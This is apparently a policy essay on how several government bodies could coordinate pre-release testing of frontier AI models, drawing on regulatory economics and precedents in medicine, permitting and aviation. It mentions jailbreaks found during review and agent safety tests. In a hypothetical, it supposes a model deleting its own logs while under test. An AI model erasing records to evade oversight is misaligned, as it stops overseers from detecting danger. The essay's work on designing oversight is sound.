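A customer who is tired of waiting for a closed model to clear review can download an open one instead. A developer can also avoid the review by releasing its model openly, but it can't take that release back. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to do this with their best models, because they make their money by selling access. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so giving a model away costs it much less.

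Competition with China is a simpler explanation for the exemption than a favour to Meta and Nvidia, and the AFP story treats it as the likely one. The government also has no practical way to make a Chinese developer submit a model before release. The evidence of a favour is thin: both companies attended the August meeting, but the exemption helps Chinese developers at least as much, and no American company would lobby for that.

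The exemption weakens the safety case for delaying closed models. According to Anthropic's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find. If those tests are right, delaying a closed model would do little to stop an attacker who only wanted vulnerabilities of that kind. A delay could still help against attackers who need abilities that no open model has.

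### Why separate overseers are harder to capture

Extra vetoes may give agencies more chances to extract rents, but having several reviewers can also protect against any that are too friendly to the developer. Susan Rose-Ackerman, an American scholar of corruption, argued in the 1970s that if police officers have overlapping beats, a criminal who bribes one can still be arrested by another, so each bribe is worth less to him.

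Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of winning over any one reviewer through bribes, job offers or friendship, and that its chances with each reviewer are independent. With a single reviewer, it gets a dangerous model through 30% of the time. If it needs approval from all three of three reviewers, it succeeds 2.7% of the time. If approval from any one of the three is enough, it succeeds 65.7% of the time.

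Extra vetoes protect the public from a developer with too much influence, but they also help a rival that wants to block a safe model. With three vetoes, the rival has to win over only one reviewer, and it succeeds 65.7% of the time.

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) model regulators who may serve their own interests. They find that splitting the tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators can leave each with less room for wasteful deals with the firm. Roughly, a regulator who knows only part of the firm's situation has less to offer it. The result holds under different assumptions about preferences and timing, but only if the regulators offer terms the firm would accept whatever its circumstances.

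Their theory supports dividing the work between agencies more than duplicating it. If CAISI examined biological risks and the NSA examined hacking, neither could clear a developer alone. Two agencies running the same hacking tests would fit the police example better.

Dividing regulation among agencies has costs even in theories that explain why governments do it. In Martimort (1999), *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, two regulators who act one after the other reduce the extra profit a firm makes from knowing more than they do, but the outcome is less efficient than under a single regulator. Martimort thinks governments accept the inefficiency because they can't reliably commit to keeping their promises.

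All of this assumes that a developer has to win over each reviewer separately. CAISI and the NSA both answer to the president, so a company with allies in the White House might need to persuade only one office. UK AISI is outside that chain of command, so it is a more useful check on capture than another American reviewer would be. But it depends on developers for access and may not want to offend them.

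Outside groups can check regulatory capture without holding a veto. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) considers a regulator that may side with the industry, and a public hearing in which advocacy groups can try to change its proposals. Such groups make it harder for the regulator to favour the industry quietly, and they can't demand anything in return for approval because nobody needs their permission. But they need to know what the regulator is proposing, which they can't when the framework and its threshold are secret.

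### Telling rent-seeking from honest disagreement

Two reviewers can disagree because one wants something for itself, or because they have different evidence and different views about acceptable risk. From outside, the two cases can look the same on any given day. They should differ over a series of reviews:

| What to look at | If the body is rent-seeking | If it honestly disagrees |
|---|---|---|
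| What ends its objection | Money, access or a bigger role, even with the flaw still there | A fix that it has tested, or new evidence |
| What it asks for | Things it can use outside the review | Things the tests need |
| How it treats similar flaws | Depends on the developer's relations with officials | Much the same for every developer |
| When it objects | Late, when delay costs the most | Soon after it gets the result |
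| What it does with another body's good results | Ignores them and insists on its own full review | Checks them and tests something else |

No single row is decisive. An honest reviewer may repeat a test because it doubts the first team's method, or object late because it got the model late.

The evidence from the Fable 5 affair is mixed on these measures. Anthropic fixed the bypass, which is consistent with an honest objection, but it also had to promise access and computing power. The government restricted Fable but not GPT-5.5, and officials justified this by citing the greater abilities of the model behind Fable. Two weeks later they also held back OpenAI's next model, so Anthropic was not the only target.

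The Aceh study suggests another test: watching how the remaining bodies behave when one leaves. In Aceh, the remaining officers demanded larger bribes. An honest AI reviewer might also do more if another dropped out, because it could no longer rely on that body's work. Longer testing would therefore be weak evidence of rent-seeking, but a sudden demand for a say over the developer's customers would be more suspicious.

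Developers' complaints are weak evidence by themselves. The drivers Olken and Barron interviewed reported more than twice the bribes that surveyors had observed while riding along, perhaps because the drivers hoped to get more money from their bosses. A developer that says review delayed it by two months has a similar reason to exaggerate. Dated records of what each body asked for, why, and what the developer provided would be far more useful, and an inspector with clearance could compare them even if the test results stayed secret.

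Publicity alone may have some effect. Olken and Barron released their first results at a press conference in April 2006, and the provincial newspaper led with the story for four days. About two weeks later, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell by more than a quarter, and the police raided one that was collecting illegal payments. The estimated size of the fall depends on the estimation method. A government can also hide an AI review much more easily than a roadblock.

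## Assigning, ordering and timing the reviews

Whether reviewers overlap is a separate question from whether they coordinate. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) describes the harm that follows when lawmakers confuse the two, using Congress's restructuring of bank regulation as its example. CAISI and the NSA overlap because both test for hacking, but there is no public sign that they share a schedule. Merging them would fix the lack of coordination but also end the overlap, whereas a shared schedule would fix it and keep two separate opinions.

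### One authority or several

A single testing authority would have one queue, one budget and one set of secure accounts. It could put scarce specialists on the same team, and a developer would face one set of demands instead of the combined demands of several reviewers. If the authority passed a dangerous model, it would be clear who was responsible.

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, doubt that merging American agencies is usually the answer. Congress rarely agrees to it, because committees, officials and interest groups defend the agencies they already deal with. The president can't carry out a large merger alone. And the old quarrels may continue inside the merged agency. The Department of Homeland Security took over work from more than 40 agencies after the 2001 attacks, yet disputes over drug investigations continued, and congressional auditors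 warned that these could lead to duplicated work and put officers at risk.

The political obstacles look smaller for AI. CAISI is tiny and no statute establishes it, so a president could probably move most of its work without Congress's approval. Homeland Security is also an extreme comparison, since merging two teams of AI testers is much easier than bringing the Coast Guard and the immigration service into one department.

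A merger's effect on detection is more worrying. A single team with one set of tests would have blind spots that nobody outside it could notice. A merger would also concentrate a great deal of power. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory review and describes two ways to run it. One is to let CAISI decide which models to release. CAISI could easily use classified information, but it might become as slow as the FDA, and a president could misuse its power, as Sexton thinks happened with Fable 5.

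His other option is licensed private verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act. They may be quicker, but they would struggle to get classified information. They may also be further from politics, though perhaps not by much, since under the bill a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can then restrict the model. Sexton points out that nobody, public or private, would have to decide before launch whether to block a model.

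The body that decides whether to release a model can be separate from those that test it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a "release gate", where a regulator authorises a model based on tests run by independent bodies, and can ask for more tests or better safeguards first. Several bodies then have a chance to find a danger, but the developer waits for only one decision. This seems better than merging the bodies completely, provided the regulator can't quietly ignore the testers.

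### What a lead reviewer needs

A lead reviewer receives the submission, assigns the work and answers for the combined result. This removes much of the repeated paperwork and gives the lead a reason to notice when no one is testing for a risk such as loss of control. But a lead that poorly understands a risk can assign the work on it badly, and the other bodies may be less careful because the lead is responsible for the result.

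Naming a lead agency achieves little by itself, as American power companies found. A transmission line across federal land can need approval from several agencies, any of which can block it. In 2005 Congress responded to delays by telling the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year that put the department in the lead, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the nine signed another agreement, which gave the lead to the department that managed the land, or to the main energy regulator for other projects. It also replaced one-by-one review with a joint process, set deadlines and required a single record of the evidence.

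The new leads already had a substantive decision to make about each line, which may be why the agencies expected them to do better. Freeman and Rossi approve of the new agreement, but they wrote little more than two years after it, which is early to judge an agreement about power lines. Freeman had also worked on several of the initiatives they describe when she was at the White House.

A lead also needs some hold over the other agencies. Freeman and Rossi arrange the usual legal tools by how tightly they bind the agency that makes the decision:

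| Tool | What the deciding agency must do | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional consultation | Nothing, but it may ask others | Pesticide registration |
| Compulsory consultation | Ask, then use its own judgement | Federal projects that may threaten protected species |
| Public response | Publish the advice and its reply | Pesticide rules, if the other department comments within 30 days |
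| Default position | Follow the advice unless it publishes findings that this would conflict with its legal duties | Hydropower licences |
| Concurrence | Get the other agency's agreement | Rules on coal-mining waste |

A review's label can mislead about how much power the reviewer has. Consultation over protected species, for example, works almost like a veto, because an agency that ignores the advice risks penalties and may lose in court.

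Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA's director to consult several officials about which models count as "covered", but doesn't require the director to answer them. Requiring a written reply would be an easy improvement. It would let CAISI learn why the NSA set aside any of its results, even if those results and the reply stayed classified.

Agencies more often rely on memoranda of understanding, which are short agreements about who does what. These are quick to write and easy to change, but courts generally can't enforce them, and agencies sometimes neglect them. Freeman and Rossi suggest including expiry dates and measures of progress. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, used their study as the basis for a recommendation on such agreements, joint rules and consultation.

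### Giving each body its own risk

The lead could assign hacking to the NSA, biology and chemistry to CAISI, and safeguards to UK AISI. That would remove duplicated tests and most free riding. The FDA and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in 1954, when they agreed that only one of them would normally bring a case over a given prescription-drug advertisement.

A strict division of the work removes the second opinion. With the detection rates used earlier, going from two independent biology reviewers to one cuts detection from 84% to 60%. If both had the same 30% blind spot, detection would fall from 68.6% to 60%, which is much easier to accept. So a strict division makes most sense where the second team would only have repeated the first team's tests.

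Boundaries between reviewers also create gaps. Fifteen American agencies share responsibility for food safety. The FDA covers most food, while the Department of Agriculture covers meat, poultry and processed egg products. Government auditors found in 2008 that this arrangement produced inconsistent oversight and poor coordination. AI risks are at least as hard to separate. If a model breaks into a laboratory's network to copy a pathogen's genome, the hacking and biology teams could each reasonably think the other was responsible for reviewing that risk.

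One body should therefore be responsible for whatever doesn't fit the list. The lead could keep two teams with different methods on the most serious risks and apply the strict division only to the rest.

### One submission and a shared clock

With a single submission, the developer prepares one file and one means of access to the model for all reviewers. This is meant to reduce delays like the 45 days that local researchers took to submit one project to 14 ethics boards. However, any mistake in the file reaches every reviewer.

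Reviewers can share evidence and still analyze it separately. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the highway safety agency NHTSA wrote a joint rule for cars, they formed joint technical teams and pooled their data. NHTSA changed parts of its computer model after seeing the EPA's research, but each agency kept its own model, according to Freeman and Rossi. AI reviewers could work the same way if a shared file gave them logs, test results and model access, and each team chose its own tests.

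Under a shared clock, all the reviews start on the same day and all the reports are due on the same date. The best-known case in medicine is Project Orbis, which the FDA began in 2019 with the Australian and Canadian regulators. Other regulators, including the British one, joined later. A company submits a cancer medicine to several regulators at about the same time. The regulators share their assessments and discuss them on joint calls, but each country makes its own decision.

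FDA staff and their partners reported that they received 60 applications, covering 16 projects, in the first year, to June 2020. The typical partner got its application less than three weeks after the FDA did, so patients abroad did not have to wait for an American decision before their own regulator began its review. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at the partner agencies.

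These are the organisers' own numbers, and they come from cancer medicines that regulators had a reason to hurry. They measure speed, not whether regulators who talk every few weeks start making the same mistakes.

Under Orbis, the FDA can approve a drug for Americans while Canada is still reviewing it. AI testing lacks this advantage because a developer usually wants to launch everywhere at once, so the slowest reviewer with a veto sets the date for every country. If a country's objection held back the model only in that country, AI review would be much more like Orbis, though hackers there could still get around the restriction.

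FAST-41, an American permitting law passed in 2015, puts more weight on the timetable. It covers large construction projects whose sponsors ask to join. A lead agency draws up a plan with the other agencies, and a public website lists the date by which each should finish. An agency that misses its date has to explain why and give a new one. Longer extensions need approval from the director of a permitting council, who also mediates disputes about the dates. If mediation fails, the White House budget office settles them.

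This should discourage an agency from deliberately stalling a file, because everyone can see who has it. It is harder to say how much time the law has saved, because sponsors volunteer for the public timetable and may be better prepared than other companies. Comparing their projects with everyone else's is therefore weak evidence.

Either kind of review clock has to start early. Freeman and Rossi cite offshore drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, where the approving agency had apparently decided before government ocean scientists raised their concerns. Someone who starts reviewing an AI model after the developer has told customers the launch date is in much the same position.

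### What happens when the deadline passes

The two obvious rules for a late review are to make the model wait until the review is finished or to let the developer go ahead without it. The first gives a slow agency a veto even if it never objects, and the second means an agency can lose its say because it is short of staff.

The American AI Security Act takes the second approach. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days to examine a covered model, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government did not finish in time.

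The cost of this rule depends on how often reviews overrun. As before, let review times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days, and let a completed review catch 60% of dangerous models. If an unfinished review catches nothing, the results are:

| Developer may release after | Reviews still unfinished | Dangerous models caught | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 60% | 30 days |
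| 60 days | 14% | 52% | 26 days |
| 30 days | 37% | 38% | 19 days |

A 60-day limit saves only four days on average and lowers detection by eight percentage points. That is a bad trade if a missed danger could be catastrophic. The limit does protect developers from the rare review that lasts half a year, a benefit that the average obscures.

The assumption that an unfinished review catches nothing is too pessimistic, since a team will often report a serious flaw as soon as it sees one. But the most dangerous models may take the longest to test, because each worrying result leads to more tests, and in that case the rule would release the most dangerous models.

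Deadlines can affect even reviews that finish on time. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that medicines the FDA approved in the two months before its deadlines were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed their data, but it is plausible that people rush as a deadline approaches.

A gentler rule could stop the clock while the reviewers wait for an answer from the developer, which would remove the developer's reason to delay. Another could allow release to trusted partners at the deadline, but not yet to the public. A third could let the lead hand the unfinished tests to another team. Any of these seems better than releasing the model to everyone because a government office was too busy to finish its review on time.

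Someone also has to choose a sensible number of days for the review. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish how long building and checking each take. If checking took 50 days and the law allowed 30, people could then see the problem before anything went wrong.

### When the reviewers disagree

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the decision to a rocket launch. The launch director asks each station in turn, and any station can hold the launch by answering "no-go", without having to win an argument first.

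The rule's weakness is false alarms. In the earlier example, letting any one of three reviewers veto a release stopped 257 safe models out of every thousand. A launch team can usually try again the next day, but a reviewer's objection to an AI model might last a month.

A compromise is to let any reviewer hold a release for, say, five days while a separate arbiter examines the evidence. If every false alarm ended after five days, those 257 stops would add up to about 1,300 days of delay, compared with about 7,700 if each lasted a month. This would work only if the arbiter is good at telling real dangers from false alarms. An arbiter who overruled half of the correct holds would undo much of the benefit of having three reviewers.

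A rule like the one for hydropower could restrain the arbiter, who would have to follow the advice of the body that knows a risk best or give written reasons for rejecting it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also want a named person to be responsible for such decisions, and evidence that somebody had used or tested the power to stop a release.

Choosing the arbiter is harder. Freeman and Rossi think that when agencies refuse to cooperate, someone above them has to step in. After the financial crisis, Congress created a council of regulators for this purpose, chaired by the Treasury Secretary. For AI, the obvious equivalent is in the White House, but Sexton fears that favouritism would come from there.

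Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, has nearly the opposite concern, that when Congress orders agencies to coordinate, it can blur who answers to the president and give the agencies some of the independence of a regulatory commission. Shah would involve the president from the start. After the Fable 5 affair, a little more distance from the president seems less of a drawback. But an arbiter who answers to nobody would be no better, so it would need to explain its decisions to Congress, in secret if necessary.

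### The American arrangements by the same tests

By late 2026, Washington had three coordinating groups and several proposals for better ones, but these groups and proposals cover little of what the earlier examples suggest is needed.

| Arrangement | Latest known status | Who leads or decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS task force | In May 2026, the group due to test models | CAISI oversees it | None known |
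| Super Intelligence Force | Announced 4 October 2026 | Jay Clayton | None known |
| Justice Department task force | Announced 5 November 2026 | Two senior department officials | None known |
| American AI Security Act | In House committees on 17 November 2026 | NSA reviews, Commerce writes the rules | 30 days, plus up to 30 |
| Third Way proposal | Memo of 20 August 2026 | CAISI or licensed verifiers | Any block must have a time limit |
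| Federation of American Scientists proposal | Article of 9 October 2026 | Research centres assess, agencies decide | None proposed |

TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, comes closest to a lead reviewer with a team. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists its members as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The group therefore brings together hackers, nuclear scientists and biologists. CAISI's predecessor announced a task force of the same name in November 2024, though the article calls the group new.

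Formally, TRAINS is the task force where CAISI should have shared its knowledge of Fable's safeguards and the NSA its knowledge of Mythos. But a month after the article, the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 without review by other agencies, and the June order created a separate process led by the NSA. Because its own members can bypass it, TRAINS is in the same position as the Department of Energy after 2006.

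The Super Intelligence Force might have the authority that TRAINS lacks. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that President Trump announced it after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies. It is probably the "task force" that agreed the Accord's deadlines with those companies in December. It is unclear whether it can settle a dispute between CAISI and the NSA, or set a deadline for either of them. If it can, it would be the natural arbiter, but otherwise it just gives developers another office to deal with.

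The Justice Department's task force coordinates investigations and does not review models. It can still affect a review, because the developer might also face a criminal inquiry over the same incident. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the group is meant to keep the department's offices from interfering with each other and to serve as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI case, bring charges or settle. They don't appear to need its permission, but Bracewell expects the extra step to slow cases down.

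That task force has also absorbed the department's earlier group for challenging state AI laws. The same people who reduce overlap between federal prosecutors may therefore try to exclude the states altogether rather than coordinate with them.

Of the proposals, the American AI Security Act sets the clearest timetable. It covers cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats, a broader range than the June order, and requires another review after a model is substantially modified. It also makes the NSA the main judge of subjects that CAISI already tests. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said in November that outside testers can help but lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government. That is a fair argument for government review, but it has little bearing on whether one agency should do all of it.

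The bill is still far from becoming law. Gottheimer announced it on 18 September. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported it as introduced at that time, but MeriTalk dates the formal introduction to 10 November. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

Third Way's plan is broader and vaguer. Sexton wants continuous testing, early access for people who defend critical infrastructure, and decisions that officials can reverse. Both of his options would give CAISI at least $100 million a year. That money would help with the queue whatever else Congress did. But he doesn't say who would settle a disagreement between CAISI and the intelligence agencies he wants it to consult.

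Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists is narrower, since it would only add an outside check on how the NSA designates models. The research centres she has in mind can take little outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. However, the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose them, so they would be better placed to catch a technical error than to tell the NSA that its whole approach was wrong. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money, but expects the centres' existing contracts and secure buildings to keep the cost down.

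None of the six discusses UK AISI, which found the most serious problems in GPT-5.6's safeguards. An American lead reviewer couldn't give UK AISI orders but could agree on a start date with it.

### The same model on two calendars

The last comparison uses a hypothetical model and three reviewers. CAISI and UK AISI each need 20 days, and the NSA needs 30. Each reviewer takes five days to set up if it works alone. The model has one serious flaw, a jailbreak that UK AISI finds on its fifth day of testing, and the developer needs ten days to build a filter that blocks it.

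Without coordination, the three reviewers work one after another, with UK AISI last, and each reports only at the end. Nobody has agreed which tests to repeat after a fix, so all three repeat their reviews, this time in parallel. With coordination, a lead reviewer handles the set-up before the model is ready, starts everyone at the same time and decides in advance which tests to repeat after a fix.

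| Day | Without coordination | With a lead reviewer and a shared clock |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | – | Developer sends one file; the lead assigns the work and opens the accounts |
| 0 | CAISI begins its set-up | All three teams begin testing |
| 5 | CAISI begins testing | UK AISI finds the jailbreak and tells the developer and the lead |
| 15 | CAISI is still testing | The filter is ready; UK AISI attacks it, and the NSA switches to the new version |
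| 20 | CAISI is still testing | UK AISI finishes; CAISI finishes and repeats a sample of its tests on the new version |
| 25 | CAISI finishes; the NSA begins its set-up | The NSA is still testing |
| 30 | The NSA begins testing | The NSA finishes; all reports are in |
| 33 | The NSA is still testing | The lead settles any disagreement; partners get the model |
| 60 | The NSA finishes; UK AISI begins its set-up | – |
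| 65 | UK AISI begins testing | – |
| 70 | UK AISI finds the jailbreak | – |
| 85 | UK AISI reports it | – |
| 95 | The filter is ready; all three start again | – |
| 125 | The NSA finishes; partners get the model | – |

The coordinated process is 92 days faster. Working in parallel saves 60 days, even if nothing else changes. The rule against full repeats saves another 25. Early set-up and early reporting save five days each, and the lead's decision adds three.

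The calendar assumes that the Americans let UK AISI start on day 0, though the Americans reportedly did not want this in September. If UK AISI had to wait until day 30, it would find the jailbreak on day 35 and finish on day 50, and the release would be delayed by at least 20 days. The NSA would also have spent its whole review on a version of the model that customers never got.

Some of the ways to save time could make the reviews miss problems. If UK AISI tells the other teams about the jailbreak on day 5, they may stop looking for jailbreaks themselves, so the lead might share the details only with the developer until the other teams have recorded their own results. If the lead assigns biology to CAISI alone, a danger that CAISI misses may reach the public. A second biology team could work during the same 30 days without delaying the launch, but the lead would have to find one that wasn't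 already reviewing another developer's model.

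## Sharing findings and relying on another body's review

A lead reviewer that starts three teams on the same day also has to decide when they may see each other's results. Sharing early avoids repeated work. If UK AISI has shown that a jailbreak works, CAISI doesn't need to spend two days rediscovering it. But a team that knows another has passed a model will tend to read its own unclear results as a pass. If the teams never share, each may dismiss an odd result that would look alarming if it knew the others had seen it too.

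### What copying costs

Take the three reviewers from the earlier example, who each catch 60% of dangerous models and wrongly stop 10% of safe ones. Any of them can stop a release. Suppose the second and third know the first one's verdict and sometimes simply adopt it:

| How often the second and third copy the first | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.6% | 27.1% |
| Half the time | 80.4% | 18.8% |
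| 80% of the time | 69.0% | 13.6% |
| Always | 60% | 10% |

If reviewers copy 80% of the time, three reviews detect a dangerous model only nine percentage points more often than one review does. The three reviewers would all give the same verdict on such a model 82% of the time, compared with 28% if they worked independently. An official who took unanimity as a sign of quality would therefore prefer copied reviews to independent ones, even though copied reviews detect fewer dangerous models.

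A small team with a borderline result has a decent reason to treat it as a fluke and pass the model if a larger, better-funded team saw nothing wrong. This causes problems when a third team sees two passes and doesn't know that one depended on the other.

Keeping all findings separate can also hide a danger. Suppose three teams test a model and each sees it delete its own logs twice, when harmless glitches would cause this an average of 0.5 times per team. About 9% of teams would see two or more deletions by chance, so each team might reasonably move on. The three teams would see six or more in total by chance less than 0.5% of the time, but they can't know the total unless they share their counts.

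### Separate verdicts, then shared evidence

A simple procedure keeps most of both benefits:

1. Each team writes down what it will test and what would count as a bad result. It then tests alone and gives the lead reviewer a dated verdict, with its confidence and a list of what it left out.
2. Once every verdict is in, the teams exchange logs, code and transcripts, and rerun each other's tests where they doubt them.
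3. They write one list of the findings they all accept, the findings they still dispute, with reasons, and the risks nobody tested. A team may change its verdict, but the original stays on record beside its reason for changing.

As in the coordinated calendar, an urgent flaw should still go to the developer and the lead at once.

In the example, having reviewers reach their first verdicts separately keeps the detection rate at 93.6%. If sharing findings then exposed half of the false alarms, the false alarm rate would fall to about 13.6%, the same as among reviewers who copy 80% of the time. A confident majority could talk a correct dissenter out of a real finding, so the original verdicts need to be kept.

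The best AI example is the first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies founded in November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the same set of school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by more than five percentage points, so they shared code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted the final answer in different ways. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

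Singapore would have had little reason to doubt its 89.9% if it had tested alone. If it had seen the American score first, it might have adjusted its settings until the numbers matched, without anyone learning why they had differed. The teams were not fully independent, since their experts met every week, and a school mathematics test involves no dangerous secrets. But reviewers of dangerous abilities would want to follow the same steps of producing separate results, sharing evidence and correcting the score.

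The institutes also got different scores on a reading test in the same exercise, but the difference didn't need correcting. The American institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their prompts. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the highest score would matter most, and averaging the three would hide it, because an attacker can also spend time improving prompts.

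### Later joint tests

The network ran two more exercises in 2025. One tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The other tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking (UK AISI, *International joint testing exercise*).

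The institutes prepared about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test agents on fraud and leaks. Singapore ran the main tests, and other members translated tasks and checked results in languages they knew. One agent behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language and the other in at most 35%, compared with up to 99% in the earlier exercise on conversations. The models and tasks had changed, so the results of the two exercises are only roughly comparable.

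The institutes had two AI models judge whether the agents behaved safely, then had people check their judgments. One judge disagreed with the people on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, and in most languages the judges were too lenient. Review bodies that all rely on such judges would pass much of the same unsafe behaviour.

In the hacking tests, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia started from the same settings and then each varied different ones. The agents ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores. Faulty software can also cause institutes that share tests to miss the same things.

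The exercise also gives a reason to share raw results. In the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that raising a model's "temperature", a setting that makes its output more random, hurt Model E and had no effect on Model F. UK AISI's summary swaps the two models, so a tester who relied on it would worry about the wrong one.

All three exercises were meant to improve testing methods. None was a pre-release review of a frontier model, and nobody had to delay a launch or disclose a secret because of the results.

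### Four degrees of reliance

Reviewers can rely on each other a little or almost completely:

| Degree | What one body takes from another | What it still does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common formats | A way to describe tests and results | Everything else | The network's guidance for evaluators |
| Shared raw results | Logs, code and transcripts | Its own tests, analysis and decision | The 2024 mathematics test |
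| Accepted tests | A finished assessment | Its own decision, and extra tests if needed | US government checks of cloud services |
| Mutual recognition | The decision itself | Steps in if something goes wrong | Product certificates valid across the EU |

Common formats take little effort and leave each reviewer free to disagree. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, finished its first guidance document in July 2026. The document covers the choice of benchmarks, settings, scoring and logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members had already agreed that others should be able to repeat an evaluation from its report. Members and the industry representatives they met had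 not agreed on how flexible a report template should be.

Good reporting also prevents disputes over results that don't conflict. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, its score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%, so a second team that reports 87% on its own 100 questions may not disagree with the first.

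### One audit or one security package for several agencies

A pacemaker manufacturer may sell in many countries, and each country's regulator wants to know that the factory is well run. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a recognised auditing organisation inspects the manufacturer once for all the participating regulators. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists the members as Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, with the EU and the UK among the observers. The auditors' standard report covers what every participating regulator needs, according to an FDA letter.

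Each regulator decides how far to trust that report. Intertek SAI Global, a firm that helps manufacturers get certified, says that since 2019 Canada has accepted only this report for devices above its lowest-risk class. Australia treats the report as part of its evidence and may ask for more documents. Brazil accepts it in place of an inspection only if an earlier inspection went well, and Japan has used it on a trial basis to excuse some manufacturers from visits. FDA's *Use of MDSAP* lets the report replace only routine inspections, so the agency can still send its own inspectors when it suspects a problem.

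The regulators tested the scheme from 2014 to 2016 and judged it viable. But they were evaluating their own scheme, and it could be viable yet still catch fewer bad factories than separate inspections did.

The audit examines how a company runs its factory, not whether a particular pacemaker is safe. Its closest AI equivalent is the White House Accord's audit of a developer's controls, and one such audit could probably serve several governments. Governments should be slower to rely on a single shared test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, because testers have no settled method for that and a second test is more useful.

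FedRAMP, the American programme for checking the security of cloud services, lets federal agencies reuse a security assessment. ITIF's *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020) reports that, at the time, each agency still had to review the security package and issue its own authorisation even after a central board had approved the service. The board was so short of resources that it typically reviewed only three providers a quarter.

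In December 2022 Congress pressed agencies more strongly to reuse assessments. *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* (2023), a section of the U.S. Code published on GovInfo, requires an agency to look for an existing authorisation first, use its assessments where practicable and presume they are adequate. The agency can still ask for more if it has "a demonstrable need for additional security requirements". If it finds the material "wholly or substantially deficient", it must add its reasons to the authorisation package. A board periodically reviews such findings. The section lapses in December 2027 unless Congress renews it.

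Requiring reviewers to explain why they reject another body's findings would suit AI review well, much like requiring the NSA to answer the officials it consults. A reviewer that repeated work only to protect its authority would have to make up another reason. But presuming that earlier reviews are adequate also leads agencies to copy them by default. If every agency relies on one reviewer's tests, and those tests catch 60% of dangerous models, the whole system catches 60%. The White House's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, a memo to agencies, therefore calls for FedRAMP to have enough expertise to check companies' security claims itself.

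### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long relied on one another. The regulator in the country where a company designs an aircraft certifies it, and other regulators then usually concentrate on new or unusual features. For the 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The European regulator, EASA, largely accepted the FAA's conclusions.

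The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing gave the software much more power over the tail than it had first described to the FAA. Two aircraft crashed after false sensor readings set off the software, killing 346 people. After the crashes, in October 2019, an international team of aviation regulators reported that certification documents had not kept up with Boeing's change. The FAA had received information about the software in fragments, through separate groups, which made its importance hard to see.

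On this software, the FAA and EASA mostly repeated the judgement of those who had reviewed it before them, much like the reviewers who copy. Boeing, the FAA and EASA therefore provided less independent review than their three layers suggested.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the US regulator, the FAA. EASA then insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself, reviewed parts of the design beyond those changes, and flew its own tests in September 2020. The FAA cleared the aircraft that November, and EASA followed about ten weeks later, in January 2021. European rules let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and barred the aircraft from certain high-precision approaches. EASA also pressed for another source of data on the wing's angle to the airflow, which Boeing agreed to develop.

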